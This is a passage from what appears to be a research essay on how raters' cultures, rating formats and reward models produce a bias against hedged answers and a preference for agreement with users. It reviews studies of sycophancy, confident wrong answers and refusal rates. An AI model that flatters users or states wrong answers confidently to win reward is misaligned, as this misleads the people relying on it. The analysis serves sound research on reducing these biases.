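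Demanding work may push raters the other way. Two studies in Van Vaerenbergh and Thomas's review found that acquiescence rises when people have more to think about at once, as raters do when they check a long answer in a foreign language. How the two effects combine in raters of model answers is unknown.

### Agreeing with statements and liking to be agreed with

Raters from highly acquiescent countries might reward sycophancy. Smith and colleagues provide some support for this, having found that acquiescence was higher in cultures that valued harmony, similarity to others and openness to others' influence. People who value harmony may well dislike a chatbot that contradicts them.

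But an acquiescent person taking a survey agrees with somebody else's statement, while in a sycophantic exchange the chatbot agrees with the person. An acquiescent rater might therefore be more tolerant of disagreement, accepting a chatbot's correction more readily than other raters would and giving it a higher score.

Results for individuals also weaken the inference. Within cultural groups, people who valued harmony more were not reliably more acquiescent. Acquiescence also doesn't seem to be a single trait of agreeableness. When Smith and colleagues asked people how much they resembled the characters in short written portraits, those who gave the most positive answers were mostly not the same people who agreed most with ordinary statements. In *The impact of response styles on the stability of cross-national comparisons*, Diamantopoulos, Reynolds and Simintiras (2006) similarly found that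 national differences in response style changed with the format of the question.

Acquiescence, the tendency to say yes, could more plausibly affect whether raters catch errors. If a form asks "Is this answer correct?", a rater with this tendency will accept more wrong answers. If it asks "Does this answer contain a factual error?", the same rater will report more errors, including some that don't exist. Changing the wording could therefore reverse the effect, so a country's acquiescence score alone does not predict which answers its raters will favour.

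Openness to influence might have a more consistent effect, because a rater who is easily swayed may believe a false claim on reading it. Smith and colleagues cite cross-country comparisons in which people from collectivist cultures conformed more often. However, *Decision-making preferences for intuition, deliberation, friends or crowds*, a 2025 study across societies, found that most people preferred to rely on themselves. This held even in samples where people saw themselves as closely tied to others, although advice was relatively more popular there.

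### People's confidence in their own knowledge

Another version of the argument starts from overconfidence. If people in some countries are too sure of themselves, they may also expect others to sound sure, and so give lower ratings to a chatbot that hedges. The first question is whether countries differ in overconfidence.

Psychologists use "overconfidence" to mean three things. Overestimation is thinking you did better than you did, such as believing you got eight quiz questions right when you got five. Overplacement is thinking you outperformed more people than you did. Overprecision is being surer of a belief than the evidence warrants, and it is the closest of the three to the fault in a confident wrong answer.

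Summaries of research on culture and overconfidence can contradict each other when they mix up overprecision (being too sure of one's answers) with overplacement (rating oneself too highly against one's peers). *Cultural Differences in Answerability Judgments* (Karlsson and Allwood, 2018) cites research in which people in China, India and other Asian countries, though not Japan, were more overconfident than Westerners. *Overconfidence is universal?* (Muthukrishna, Henrich and colleagues, 2018) cites research in which East Asians were far less overconfident. These findings conflict partly because some studies measured overprecision and others measured overplacement. Based on earlier work, Muthukrishna and colleagues expected Canadians of European descent to show more overplacement than Hong Kong Chinese students but less overprecision.

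Measuring the three kinds of overconfidence separately has not produced a stable ranking of countries. *Overconfidence Across Cultures* (Moore, Dev and Goncharova, 2018) compared participants from the United States and Britain with participants from India and China, then added a second study in the United States and India. Indian participants overestimated their performance more, but neither overplacement nor overprecision differed consistently between cultures. *Cultural Differences in Overconfidence*, a conference poster by the same three researchers from May 2018, had reported greater overprecision in collectivist cultures and no systematic difference in overestimation or overplacement. These inconsistent results are weak support for a claim about rater pools.

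Muthukrishna and colleagues tried to get more honest estimates by paying for accuracy. They tested students in Japan, Hong Kong and Canada, treating Canadians of European and East Asian descent as separate groups. Each student took a mathematics test and a test of recognising emotions from pictures of eyes. Before and after each test, the student spread ten coins or tokens over ten bands, from the bottom tenth of students at their university to the top tenth. Students with coins kept any they placed in the correct band. A student who put all ten in the top band claimed to be certain of ranking there, while one who spread them evenly admitted to having no idea.

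The results varied with the task, the population and whether students had already taken the test, and the groups responded differently to the money. Some combinations produced underconfidence. A nationality that looks overconfident in one setting may not in another, and none of these studies covered rating model answers for pay.

The largest study, *Cultural determinants of the gap between self-estimated navigation ability and wayfinding performance* (Walkowiak, Coutrot and colleagues, 2023), analysed data from 383,187 people in 46 countries who had played Sea Hero Quest, a video game in which players steer a boat through waterways. Players rated their own navigation skills as very good, good, bad or very bad. Across the whole sample, people who rated themselves higher performed better, but countries with higher average self-ratings did not perform better than others. Players in Germanic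 and Near Eastern countries overestimated themselves most, and players in Nordic countries underestimated themselves most.

With so many players, chance can hardly explain the pattern, but differences in how people use rating scales might. The self-rating was one question with four answers, so people in some countries may more readily call the same level of skill "good". In personality research, *The Effect of Response Style on Self Reported Conscientiousness across 20 Countries* similarly suggests that response styles may partly explain some puzzling national rankings. Acquiescence alone would not explain the navigation results, since 96% of players in Germanic countries rated themselves good or very good, and Harzing found relatively low acquiescence in western Europe.

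Overconfidence was also greater in countries with high uncertainty avoidance, which fits the idea that people who dislike ambiguity prefer to sound sure. The strongest predictor, though, was what Hofstede called masculinity, a cultural emphasis on assertiveness and competition. Walkowiak and colleagues suggest that people in countries with more of this emphasis may feel more confident about navigation because it is a stereotypically male skill. That explanation would not apply to most questions people ask a chatbot. Germanic countries were among the most overconfident in the game, but a 2024 study, *The Influence of Culture on the Lure of Choice*, found Germans less overconfident than Americans.

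### When people think nobody knows

Karlsson and Allwood studied a choice closer to the judgement a rater makes about abstention. They asked 600 people each in China, India and Sweden six difficult questions, such as whether the polar ice will melt within 500 years and whether radiation from mobile phones is dangerous. Participants could answer yes, no, "I don't know, but I am sure somebody else knows" or "Nobody can answer that question". On all six questions, Swedes chose the last option significantly more often than people in China or India. Swedes were also less confident in their choices on every question except one about nuclear waste.

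This is some of the best evidence for a cultural effect, because the participants were judging whether a question has an answer. If a chatbot replied that nobody yet knows, raters in China and India might more often judge that reply wrong. The main result also came from a choice among four options, which is less affected by people's habits in using rating scales than a numerical rating is.

However, the samples differed in more than country. The Swedish participants were 72% women and had volunteered for psychological research, while the Indian participants were 81% men and were recruited through Mechanical Turk. The study also concerned what anyone could know, whereas a chatbot's "I don't know" may reflect only a gap in its own knowledge. Someone who believes that experts have the answer might find that reply annoying or honest. Karlsson and Allwood did not ask participants to rate such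 a reply.

### Whether overconfident people prefer confident advisers

Raters who doubt their own knowledge could penalize hedging more than overconfident raters do, because they may want an adviser who sounds certain. A rater who already feels sure of the answer may pay little attention to how the chatbot phrases it. Even a reliable ranking of countries by overconfidence would therefore not show which raters prefer a confident chatbot.

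Overconfidence might matter more by discouraging raters from checking facts. A rater who overestimates what they know has less reason to look an answer up, and so may miss more errors. In the invented pools, if the share of raters who notice an error fell from 15% to 4%, the easygoing pool would favour the confident wrong answer, even with the same attitude to hedges. If the overestimation that Moore and colleagues found in India also appears among paid raters, it would most likely affect a reward model through these missed errors. Instructions to check every fact might then remove much of the difference.

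No published study appears to have tested how people in many countries judge the same advisers speaking with more or less confidence, which is the evidence this argument most needs. Among existing research on how people respond to confidence, *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge* describes experiments in which pairs of people tried to agree on an answer, each with their own evidence. Confidence was persuasive, and it worked about as well by computer as face to face. This suggests that confidence comes across mainly through words, which makes it more likely that a chatbot's wording can persuade people too. But the partner with stronger evidence usually spoke first, so confidence was a real indication of who was right, whereas a chatbot can sound equally sure with no evidence.

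In a review of earlier work, *When leaders disclose uncertainty* notes that people value openness and honesty but also value confidence in leaders, and that existing research points in both directions. Countries could conceivably differ in which of these qualities people put first, and in how much doubt is normal in polite speech.

*Own and others' confidence in social information use* (2026) found that confident peers had disproportionate influence on people's decisions. Its participants received no feedback on who was right, like raters who never learn whether an answer was correct. The participants came from a Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic population, and the paper leaves open whether people elsewhere would react the same way. It also assumes that participants expected their peers to use the confidence scale as they did. That assumption would be harder to defend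 across countries with different response styles, because an Indian rater and a Japanese rater could interpret "80% sure" as different amounts of doubt.

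## The case that raters everywhere mark down uncertainty

Differences in how raters use a rating scale would matter much less if raters in every country shared a stronger tendency to mark down answers that admit doubt. Researchers have usually found this bias when they looked for it in human choices, reward models and AI systems that grade answers. They have also found that raters and users often favour answers that agree with the user. On this view, hiring raters from different countries only slightly changes the strength of the bias against doubt.

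For that to be true, the bias must have the same direction and a similar size in every country. Size matters because both invented pools from the first section dislike hedges, yet they favour different answers when 15% of raters notice the error. Most of the published evidence concerns the direction of the bias rather than its size.

### Why the bias could be general

A rater who can't check an answer has a sensible reason to mark down a hedge, because hedged answers are wrong more often. Zhou and colleagues gave exam questions to nine models, including versions of GPT, LLaMA-2 and Claude, usually with an instruction to express how certain they were. Answers that expressed certainty were right 53% of the time and hedged answers 32%, compared with 25% for guessing. Suppose a rater sees one confident answer and one hedged answer, and knows only that exactly one is right. If the two answers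 are otherwise unrelated, the confident one is right about 71% of the time.

In any country where people read a hedge as a sign of doubt, a rater has good reason to pick the confident answer. But a reward model trained on many such choices learns to reward confident wording, which a chat model can produce without knowing the answer.

People quickly learn to rely on confident answers over hedged ones. In a second experiment, Zhou and colleagues had 25 people play 50 rounds of a trivia game with an AI agent and told them the result of their decision after each round. When the agent hedged only its wrong answers, players came to rely on its confident answers 99% of the time and on its hedged ones about 1% of the time. Another group saw five confident wrong answers in the first 20 rounds and accepted such answers 73% of the time. Their decisions stayed worse than the first group's even after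 the agent's wording had become reliable. Raters of model answers seldom learn whether they chose correctly, so they have less chance to find out when confidence is misleading.

### A small gap in the ratings, a large one in the reward model

Zhou and colleagues then looked in the training process for the source of overconfidence. They used an open reward model from the OpenAssistant project to score replies to questions such as "What is the capital of X?" Each reply began with one of 30 common openings, such as "I think it's". The researchers also looked for hedges and strengtheners in four of the datasets used to train the model. Two came from OpenAI, one came from Anthropic, and the fourth was synthetic, judging by its name.

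| Wording | Average score from the reward model | Share of chosen texts | Share of rejected texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain statement | 4.03 | – | – |
| Strengthener | 0.82 | 2.72% | 2.95% |
| Hedge | −1.86 | 4.47% | 5.02% |

Hedges and strengtheners were both more common in the rejected texts, so raters did not reward extra certainty. When raters compared a hedged text with one containing a strengthener, they chose the hedged text 8% less often. Zhou and colleagues conclude that raters are biased against doubt rather than towards certainty. The direct comparisons only partly support this, because strengtheners did about as badly as hedges against plain text. Raters seem to have preferred plain statements to both, and readers tend to take plain statements as confident.

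The penalty for hedging in the datasets is much smaller than the reward model's. Raters chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones. If that means a split of 45.5 to 54.5, the penalty for a hedge, h, is about 0.18 points under the Bradley-Terry formula. The reward model scored a plain statement 5.89 points above a hedged one, a gap at which raters would choose the plain statement 99.7% of the time.

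Part of the difference probably comes from the test. The scored replies apparently stopped before naming a city, so little except the wording could affect the reward model's score. The texts in the datasets were full answers that differed in many ways, and a hedge in one of them might concern a minor detail, which would weaken its effect. Fein and colleagues later tested the same reward model on complete answers. On questions where it could pick out the right answer, it scored the plain version above the hedged one 64–79% of the time, a clear preference but well below 99.7%.

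Even a penalty of 0.18 could matter. If correctness is worth two points (v = 2), as in the invented pools, the confident wrong answer wins when fewer than about 11% of raters notice the error. Hosking and colleagues' raters caught only about 9% of the faulty answers when the wording was authoritative.

### What newer reward models do

The OpenAssistant model is old, and its successors penalize hedges more. Fein and colleagues also report how much less often each of their five reward models picked the right answer when that answer contained a hedge. They tested sycophancy too, by having the user suggest a wrong answer to a question the reward model could otherwise get right.

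| Reward model | Fall in accuracy when the right answer has a hedge (percentage points) | How often it favours the user's wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant's (DeBERTa) | 9.4 | 63% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 22.6 | 58% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.1 | 24% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 27.1 | 31% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 30.6 | 43% |

Even without a hedge, the older model scored the right answer above the wrong one only about half the time. It had little accuracy to lose, so its small penalty is weak evidence that it handles hedged answers well.

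Hedging a wrong answer rarely raised its score, though it should have. On nearly every test, the four newer models scored a hedged wrong answer above the same answer without a hedge in at most 28% of cases. The exception was AllenAI's model on questions with plausible wrong options, where the hedged version won 63% of the time. An earlier study, *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024), attached high or low confidence scores to identical answers, and every reward model it tested favoured high confidence. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), a review of how language models express doubt, cites work that found the same bias in a model trained by direct preference optimization, which doesn't use a separate reward model.

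These five results support the claim that the bias is widespread, but less strongly than five independent results would, because the three Skywork models share a training pipeline. Those three differ in the underlying language model, and their penalties range from 23 to 31 points. The choice and size of the underlying model can apparently change the penalty noticeably even when the raters stay the same. A developer who found a difference of that size between reward models trained in two countries would have to rule out such causes before attributing it to culture.

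The table also suggests that penalizing hedges and rewarding agreement are separate faults. OpenAssistant's model has the smallest hedge penalty but rewards agreement with mistaken users most often. A correction tried on both faults also worked better on the hedge penalty. Fein and colleagues averaged each reward model's internal activity for hedged answers and for plain ones, and took the difference as a "hedging direction". They then removed that component from each answer's internal representation before the model scored it. The hedge penalty almost disappeared, and average accuracy on a general benchmark stayed at 70.1%. The same method could not reduce agreement with mistaken users without side effects, such as reducing agreement with users who were right.

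If raters everywhere dislike hedges, a developer may be able to remove much of that bias after training, whichever rater pool it uses. Doing so would not restore the information lost when raters failed to notice errors.

### How confident wording affects raters

Human raters also favor assertive answers, which matters because reward models might exaggerate a preference that people hardly have. Hosking and colleagues had separate groups score answers from 1 to 5 for assertiveness and for overall quality, and the two scores had a correlation of 0.68. Better answers may sound more assertive, but the experiment that varied the models' tone also suggests that raters prefer assertiveness.

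The answers written in a cautious tone received the lowest quality scores. Some of that penalty was for refusing to help, since the instruction to be cautious raised refusals from 3.5% to 24%. But raters also distrusted cautious answers that weren't refusals. In the error counts given earlier, which exclude refusals, they flagged more errors in the cautious answers than in the ordinary ones, although the cautious answers actually contained fewer.

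First impressions may explain this. To check raters' attention, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed them an answer to a different question. Raters rightly marked it as irrelevant, but they also became more likely to call it factually wrong, even though its accuracy didn't depend on the question. A poor first impression seems to lower an answer's marks on everything, and a hesitant tone could easily create that impression. This explanation isn't specific to one country, though all the raters were native English speakers.

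### Agreement with the user

Studies of both raters and users provide evidence that people reward agreement. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) took 15,000 pairs of answers from the ratings Anthropic had collected for its early assistant. They had GPT-4 compare the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy. They then fitted a model similar to Bradley-Terry, which calculates the probability that raters prefer an answer by applying the logistic function to a weighted sum of its features. Each weight estimates how much one feature helps when the others are equal.

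Matching the user's beliefs and preferences was consistently among the best predictors of which answer raters preferred, though truthfulness also helped. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points, so raters were not simply choosing whichever answer agreed with the user.

In another experiment, Sharma and colleagues collected 266 common misconceptions and compared replies that endorsed them with replies that corrected them. The reward model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2 scored the endorsement above a bare correction 95% of the time. Corrections that explained the mistake usually scored above the endorsement, although the endorsement still scored higher 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions. Much of the penalty on bare corrections was therefore for being unhelpfully short rather than for contradicting the user.

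Crowdworkers who compared the endorsements with the explained corrections also tended to choose the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They had no internet access, and the researchers had picked each endorsement as the best of 4,096 attempts. The crowdworkers were not the people who held the misconceptions, so the endorsement did not flatter them. When they chose it, they had probably failed to see that it was false. Raters in a dataset can therefore seem to prefer agreement when they are often just failing to notice errors.

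People respond well to agreement when the judgement is about them. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, 1,605 people imagined themselves in disputes where readers of an online forum had judged them to be in the wrong. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot. Each participant received either affirmation or criticism. Those who received affirmation rated the replies 9–15% higher in quality and, in the two experiments that used only AI advice, were 13% more willing to use the model again.

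Participants rated affirming replies higher whether the tone was warm or neutral, and whether they believed the adviser was a person or an AI. None of the traits Cheng, Lee and colleagues measured, including demographics and personality, significantly changed this effect. That is good evidence of a broad tendency within one country. However, it comes from personal advice, where there is often no fact to get wrong, and no participant compared an affirming reply with a critical one.

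Hired raters mostly read other people's conversations, and people are harder to please when they judge a conversation they weren't part of. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) asked 877 people to judge a chatbot's behaviour towards someone else. Participants tended to view the chatbot favourably if they saw it as excited, and unfavourably if they saw it as flattering and eager to please. Uncritical agreement had mixed associations with their views. A pool of users might therefore reward agreement more than a pool of hired raters from the same country.

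According to The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize*, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in 2025 because the model had become too sycophantic, and admitted that it had relied too much on short-term user feedback. This is consistent with users everywhere liking agreement, although it is unknown which countries the feedback came from.

Raters' dislike of doubt can also conflict with their liking for agreement. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ELEPHANT*, treat vague or hedged advice as a kind of sycophancy because it spares users a clear judgement of their behaviour. A rater who dislikes doubt would mark down such advice, but one who dislikes confrontation might reward it. The paper found that preference datasets reward sycophancy in this broader, social sense. It also notes that indirectness is polite in some cultures. The two tendencies may therefore balance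 differently from place to place.

### One AI judge in four languages

The most direct test across languages used an AI judge instead of people. In *Confidence as a Tie-Breaker*, Datta and Baitalik (2026) built a test called PolyJudge-Uncertain from 320 short factual questions. They wrote one right and one wrong answer to each question and phrased each answer in two ways, one assertive and one hedged. They did this in English, Hindi, Bengali and Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English, for a total of 5,120 answers. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, was given the correct answer to each question and judged the answers.

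| Pair of answers | Assertive answer wins | Hedged answer wins | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 1,276 | 0 | 4 |
| Both wrong | 116 | 30 | 1,134 |
| Hedged answer right, assertive answer wrong | 2 | 1,277 | 1 |

When both answers were right, the assertive one won every comparison in English, Hinglish and Bengali and 98.75% of those in Hindi, so the preference hardly differed between languages.

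Confidence hardly ever beat correctness, though. The judge knew the right answer, so d, as defined earlier, was close to 1, and wording mattered only when the answers were otherwise equal. A rater with no answer key may see a right answer and a wrong one as equal, and confident wording would then decide between them. I'm uncertain how far that comparison holds, because the judge usually declared a tie when both answers were wrong. Datta and Baitalik suggest that the judge may favour assertive answers because they look more like the short reference answer, which would make the preference partly about format.

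In a pilot of the test with 80 answers, the judge scored answers one at a time and accepted 95% of the correct assertive answers but only 60% of the correct hedged ones. Datta and Baitalik traced at least part of the gap to faulty templates, especially unnatural or ambiguous Hindi sentences. After they rewrote the templates and enlarged the test, the judge accepted 99.8% of correct assertive answers and 99.9% of correct hedged ones.

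A study of human raters could make the same mistake. If a translated hedge sounds odd in Hindi, Indian raters may mark the answer down for that, and the result will look like a national dislike of uncertainty. This is a good reason to doubt small differences between countries until native speakers have checked the wording.

### Whose preferences the studies measured

None of these human studies can show that the bias is universal, because they drew mostly on people in the United States or native English speakers elsewhere. Cheng, Lee and colleagues say their findings probably reflect American social norms and may not carry over to cultures with very different norms.

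The studies also overlap, since Zhou and colleagues and Sharma and colleagues both analysed Anthropic's ratings, most of which came from American workers. Finding both a bias against hedges and a liking for agreement in these ratings adds to what is known about those raters, but it does not widen the sample. The AI judge doesn't widen it either, because one model may have applied a single learned preference in all four languages. Its consistency is weak evidence that people in Kolkata and Chicago would agree.

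Even if raters in every country dislike hedges, small differences between countries could still matter. Suppose again that correctness is worth two points and that 9% of raters notice the error. The confident wrong answer then beats the hedged right one once h passes about 0.15. If raters choose a plain right answer over a hedged right one 52% of the time in one country and 55% in another, only the second country's raters would favour the confident wrong answer. If many more raters noticed the error, both countries' raters would favour the hedged right answer.

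No comparable figures exist for hedging across several countries, but some exist for agreement with the user. *From Preference Data to Personalization*, by Meta researchers (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), compared three sets of human choices. They came from Anthropic, Meta's own five-country dataset, Community Alignment, and Chatbot Arena, a public website where users vote between two models' answers. An AI grader placed each answer on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit endorsement of the user's claim.

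| Dataset | Chosen answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Chosen answer less agreeable | Wins for the more agreeable answer, ties excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 52% |

Raters in all three datasets leaned towards the more agreeable answer, as the general view predicts, but only slightly in the five-country dataset. Its answers were more often equally agreeable, which gave raters less to choose between. The five-country dataset still differs from the other two when these ties are left out, as in the last column.

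Agreement is often the right response, so cases where the user is wrong are more telling. On mistaken claims about morals or relationships, the more agreeable answer led by 23.4 percentage points in Chatbot Arena but trailed by 2.3 in Community Alignment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that representative pools may better capture people's preferences against misplaced agreement. That would count against the idea that changing the pool hardly matters.

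Country is only one of several possible explanations. The datasets contain different questions and answers, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues do not separate Community Alignment's results by country. In Anthropic's dataset, the lead for agreement on the same kind of mistaken claim was just 3.4 points, far below Chatbot Arena's, although neither project tried to balance its raters by country. Chatbot Arena's voters judged replies to their own requests, while Anthropic's crowdworkers had to choose as if they had written the requests.

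## The case that the rating procedure matters more than the rater

The same people can give different verdicts when a developer changes the task. A rater who scores a hedged but correct answer quickly and on its own may mark it down, but may choose that answer over a confident wrong one when shown both and given time to look up the facts. Some of the apparent difference between rater pools could therefore come from the tasks each developer set and how it combined the judgements. On this view, the procedure matters much more than where a developer hires its raters, so a developer worried about confident wrong answers should improve the procedure first.

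The argument is strongest for response styles, such as national habits of scoring generously or choosing the ends of a scale. These habits could distort a reward model trained on scores, but pairwise comparison removes most of their effect.

### What cancels in a comparison

Suppose that a rater from country c scores each answer like this:

score = a_c + b_c × quality − h_c × hedge + noise

Quality is how good the answer seems to the rater apart from any hedge. The hedge term is 1 if the answer contains a hedge and 0 otherwise. Raters who score everything generously have a high a_c, and raters who spread their scores towards the ends of the scale have a high b_c. A hedge lowers the score by h_c points, and the noise is variation from one occasion to the next.

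A rater who compares two answers picks the one they would have scored higher. Subtracting the score of the hedged right answer from that of the confident wrong one gives

lead of the wrong answer = h_c − b_c × (quality of right answer − quality of wrong answer) + noise

The generosity term a_c no longer appears. Ignoring noise, the rater prefers the wrong answer when h_c/b_c exceeds the gap in quality. This ratio is how much quality the rater would give up to avoid a hedge. Extreme responding multiplies both b_c and the hedge penalty h_c by the same factor, so it leaves the ratio unchanged.

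In an invented example, four raters use a ten-point scale, and all of them see the right answer as a 6 in quality and the wrong answer as a 5.

| Rater | a | b | h | Score for hedged right answer | Score for confident wrong answer | Choice in a comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 5.5 | 5 | Right answer |
| Generous | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 7.5 | 7 | Right answer |
| Extreme | −5 | 2 | 1 | 6 | 5 | Right answer |
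| Averse to hedges | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 5 | Wrong answer |

The generous rater makes the same choice as the ordinary one. If the developer instead kept every answer that scored at least 6, the ordinary rater would reject both answers and the generous rater would accept both, including the wrong one.

The extreme rater makes the same choice, but with a gap of one point instead of half a point. The two raters count equally if the form records only which answer is better, but the extreme rater counts double if it also records how much better, or if the developer trains on the scores themselves.

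The averse rater prefers the wrong answer on any rating form. Adding the same number of points to all of this rater's scores, or spreading them further apart, would still leave the wrong answer ahead.

Comparisons have their own biases, such as a tendency for raters to pick whichever answer comes first. Developers can offset this by showing the answers in random order. The bias then helps each answer equally often, which pulls the result towards an even split but can't change which answer is preferred overall.

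The derivation assumes that people weigh quality and hedging in the same way whether they are scoring or choosing, which may not be true. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) cites a 1971 finding that people can choose one option over another and still give the rejected option the higher score. If one answer names Sydney and the other Canberra, a rater who sees them side by side knows that at least one is wrong and has a reason to check, which would help the right answer. But if the right answer is hedged, the hedge may stand out more beside a plain statement and count against it. Comparison could therefore either raise or lower tolerance for confident wrong answers.

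### How scale habits change with the format

Smith and colleagues tested whether response styles in surveys persist when the question format changes. In one format, respondents rated their agreement with 19 statements on a six-point scale, from complete disagreement to complete agreement. In the other, they read 21 short portraits of people with different values and rated how much each person resembled them, also on a six-point scale.

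Cultural groups differed in acquiescence about as much with portraits as with statements, but the ranking of groups changed almost completely. The link with harmony and similarity to others appeared only with statements. With portraits, acquiescence was higher in cultures that valued self-reliance and consistency. Older people agreed more with the statements, while younger people more readily saw themselves in the portraits.

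A developer therefore can't assume that a country's acquiescence in a survey applies to a new rating form. This only partly supports the procedural view, because changing the format moved acquiescence to other groups without removing it.

Extreme responding persisted across the two formats more than acquiescence did. People who chose the ends of the scale for statements also tended to do so for portraits, and the same was true of cultural groups. Extreme responding would probably appear on a new rating scale too, so the surest remedy is a task without a scale. The two formats asked about different things, which might explain some of the change in acquiescence. Smith and colleagues reply that different content should have disrupted extreme responding as well.

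Diamantopoulos and colleagues varied question wording, scale type and response categories. The resulting differences in response style distorted comparisons between countries inconsistently, so subtracting a fixed amount from each country's scores would not reliably correct the distortion.

Adding points to the scale seems to help. Harzing and colleagues compared two surveys, covering the same 16 countries, about what people wanted from a job. One used a five-point scale and the other a seven-point scale. The last column below shows how much the differences between countries shrank relative to the differences within them.

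| Type of answer | Share on five-point scale | Share on seven-point scale | Fall in differences between countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle of the scale | 21.2% | 13.2% | 69% |
| Either end | 28.2% | 23.2% | 43% |
| Any agreement | 67.9% | 71.5% | 28% |
| Any disagreement | 10.3% | 14.6% | 34% |

The extra points let people express mild or fairly strong opinions without choosing the middle or an end. They had less effect on the tendency to agree, since somebody inclined to agree can do so on either scale. The first survey sampled undergraduates and the second, a few years later, sampled older MBA students, so the scale may not explain all of the difference.

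The labels on a rating scale can also differ in strength between languages. Harzing and colleagues cite research in which English speakers rated the strength of "good" at 74 and "very good" at 87, while the Japanese equivalents scored 91 and 101. Translating a rating form into Japanese could therefore change the scores even if raters' opinions stayed the same. Comparisons avoid this problem too, because raters don't have to choose between "good" and "very good".

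Harzing and colleagues also tried a task closer to a pairwise comparison. They described problems at work, such as how to reward employees, and asked people to rank the best three of seven solutions. Ranking prevents acquiescence and extreme responding, yet the countries still differed. Britain, Ireland, Canada and the United States grouped closely together. Brazil, Chile and Mexico grouped with Portugal, and India with Malaysia and the Philippines. These groups matched those from earlier cultural research better than the groups based on rating scales did.

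This result weakens the procedural view, because the differences in what people valued became clearer once the researchers removed the scale habits. If raters in some countries dislike hedges more than raters elsewhere, pairwise comparisons should reveal that difference, and the reward model should learn it.

### Identical answers in 23 languages

Automatic graders also agree much more on comparisons than on scores. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (Zhou, Resck and colleagues, 2026) compares these graders to restaurant review sites. A rating of 3.5 stars on Japan's Tabelog can mean an excellent restaurant, while 4.5 on Google Maps in the United States may mean an ordinary one. The two sites could still agree on which of two restaurants is better.

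One study tested eight evaluators on questions that each came with a better and a worse answer. Four were reward models, and four were chat models that scored answers from 1 to 5. Professional translators had put the English questions and answers into 22 other languages, so the evaluators judged the same content in 23 languages.

The evaluators usually gave the better answer the higher score, whatever the language. Their accuracy often exceeded 90%, although the averages for individual evaluators ranged from 80% to 91%. The scores varied much more between languages. Answers in Hindi, Hebrew and Arabic tended to get higher scores than answers in English, French, Italian and Spanish. For the chat models, the gap was about half a point on the five-point scale.

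Zhou, Resck and colleagues set a single pass mark, the median score, for each reward model and type of task. The share of answers that passed differed by up to 43 percentage points between languages. Even among languages where a model ranked more than 95% of pairs correctly, the gap reached 34 points.

In one of their examples, a user asks why free speech leads to hate speech. The better answer challenges that premise and the worse one accepts it. Skywork-Llama-8B, one of the reward models whose hedge penalty Fein and colleagues measured, ranked the two correctly in both English and Ukrainian. But it scored the worse answer −4.51 in English and 3.57 in Ukrainian, so under the same pass mark that answer failed in English and passed in Ukrainian.

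In the derivation's terms, each language has its own value of a. Zhou, Resck and colleagues estimated this value from the language's average score and subtracted it. After this correction, the reward models' average gap in pass rates fell from 33.4 points to 11.6.

Part of the remaining gap, corresponding to b, arose because scores were more spread out in some languages than in others, with the widest spread in English and the narrowest in Persian, Turkish and Hindi. Some answers also did better in certain languages than their overall quality and the language's average would predict. This effect accounted for 18.8% of the variation that remained after the subtraction, and it does not cancel in a comparison. It would include any penalty for hedging that varied by language, but also any effect of awkward translation. The experiment did not test hedges separately.

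These results are not evidence about the culture of raters, because no people from different countries rated the answers and each evaluator applied the same trained model to every language. The less common a language was on the web, the higher the reward models tended to score answers in it, with a rank correlation of −0.81. This pattern is a better guide to the high Hindi scores than generosity among Indian raters.

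Zhou, Resck and colleagues suspect that the models judge less strictly in languages they are less proficient in. The models did give higher scores in languages whose text they predicted less well, although this didn't explain the whole difference. The pattern also appeared in two other models used as judges. Pass rates differed between languages by 14 to 20 points for GPT-4.1-mini and 30 to 33 points for Qwen3-32B.

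Scoring every answer in one language higher would often do no harm in training, because in the idealised formula from the first section, adding the same amount to the reward of every answer to a question doesn't change the chat model's behaviour. The higher scores matter if the chat model can answer in more than one language, since it could earn more reward by switching to the one that scores higher. They also matter if a developer uses a pass mark to decide which answers to train on. A developer who saw more confident wrong answers pass in Hindi than in English might blame its Indian raters when the cause was the reward model's scale.

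### Which ratings the developer keeps

Developers also have to decide whose ratings to trust. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for people who contradicted themselves in two datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms. In PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful requests to a chatbot were, from 0 to 100. The researchers compared the ratings that the same person gave to pairs of similar prompts, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the ratings differed by at least 15 points. About 20% of the PRISM pairs and 36% of the PluriHarms pairs were inconsistent.

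Some PRISM participants rated exactly the same exchange more than once. One gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 to a chatbot's reply to "Hello", which was a friendly greeting and an offer of help. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that the first person had no real preference about a greeting, while the second may have seen the neutral answer as balanced one time and evasive the next. A rater could easily be just as inconsistent about a hedge, sometimes seeing it as honest and sometimes as dodging the question.

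In PluriHarms, removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores 13 points higher on average than the other half. Ghafouri and colleagues found that raters' demographics, politics, psychology and behaviour explained little or none of this inconsistency.

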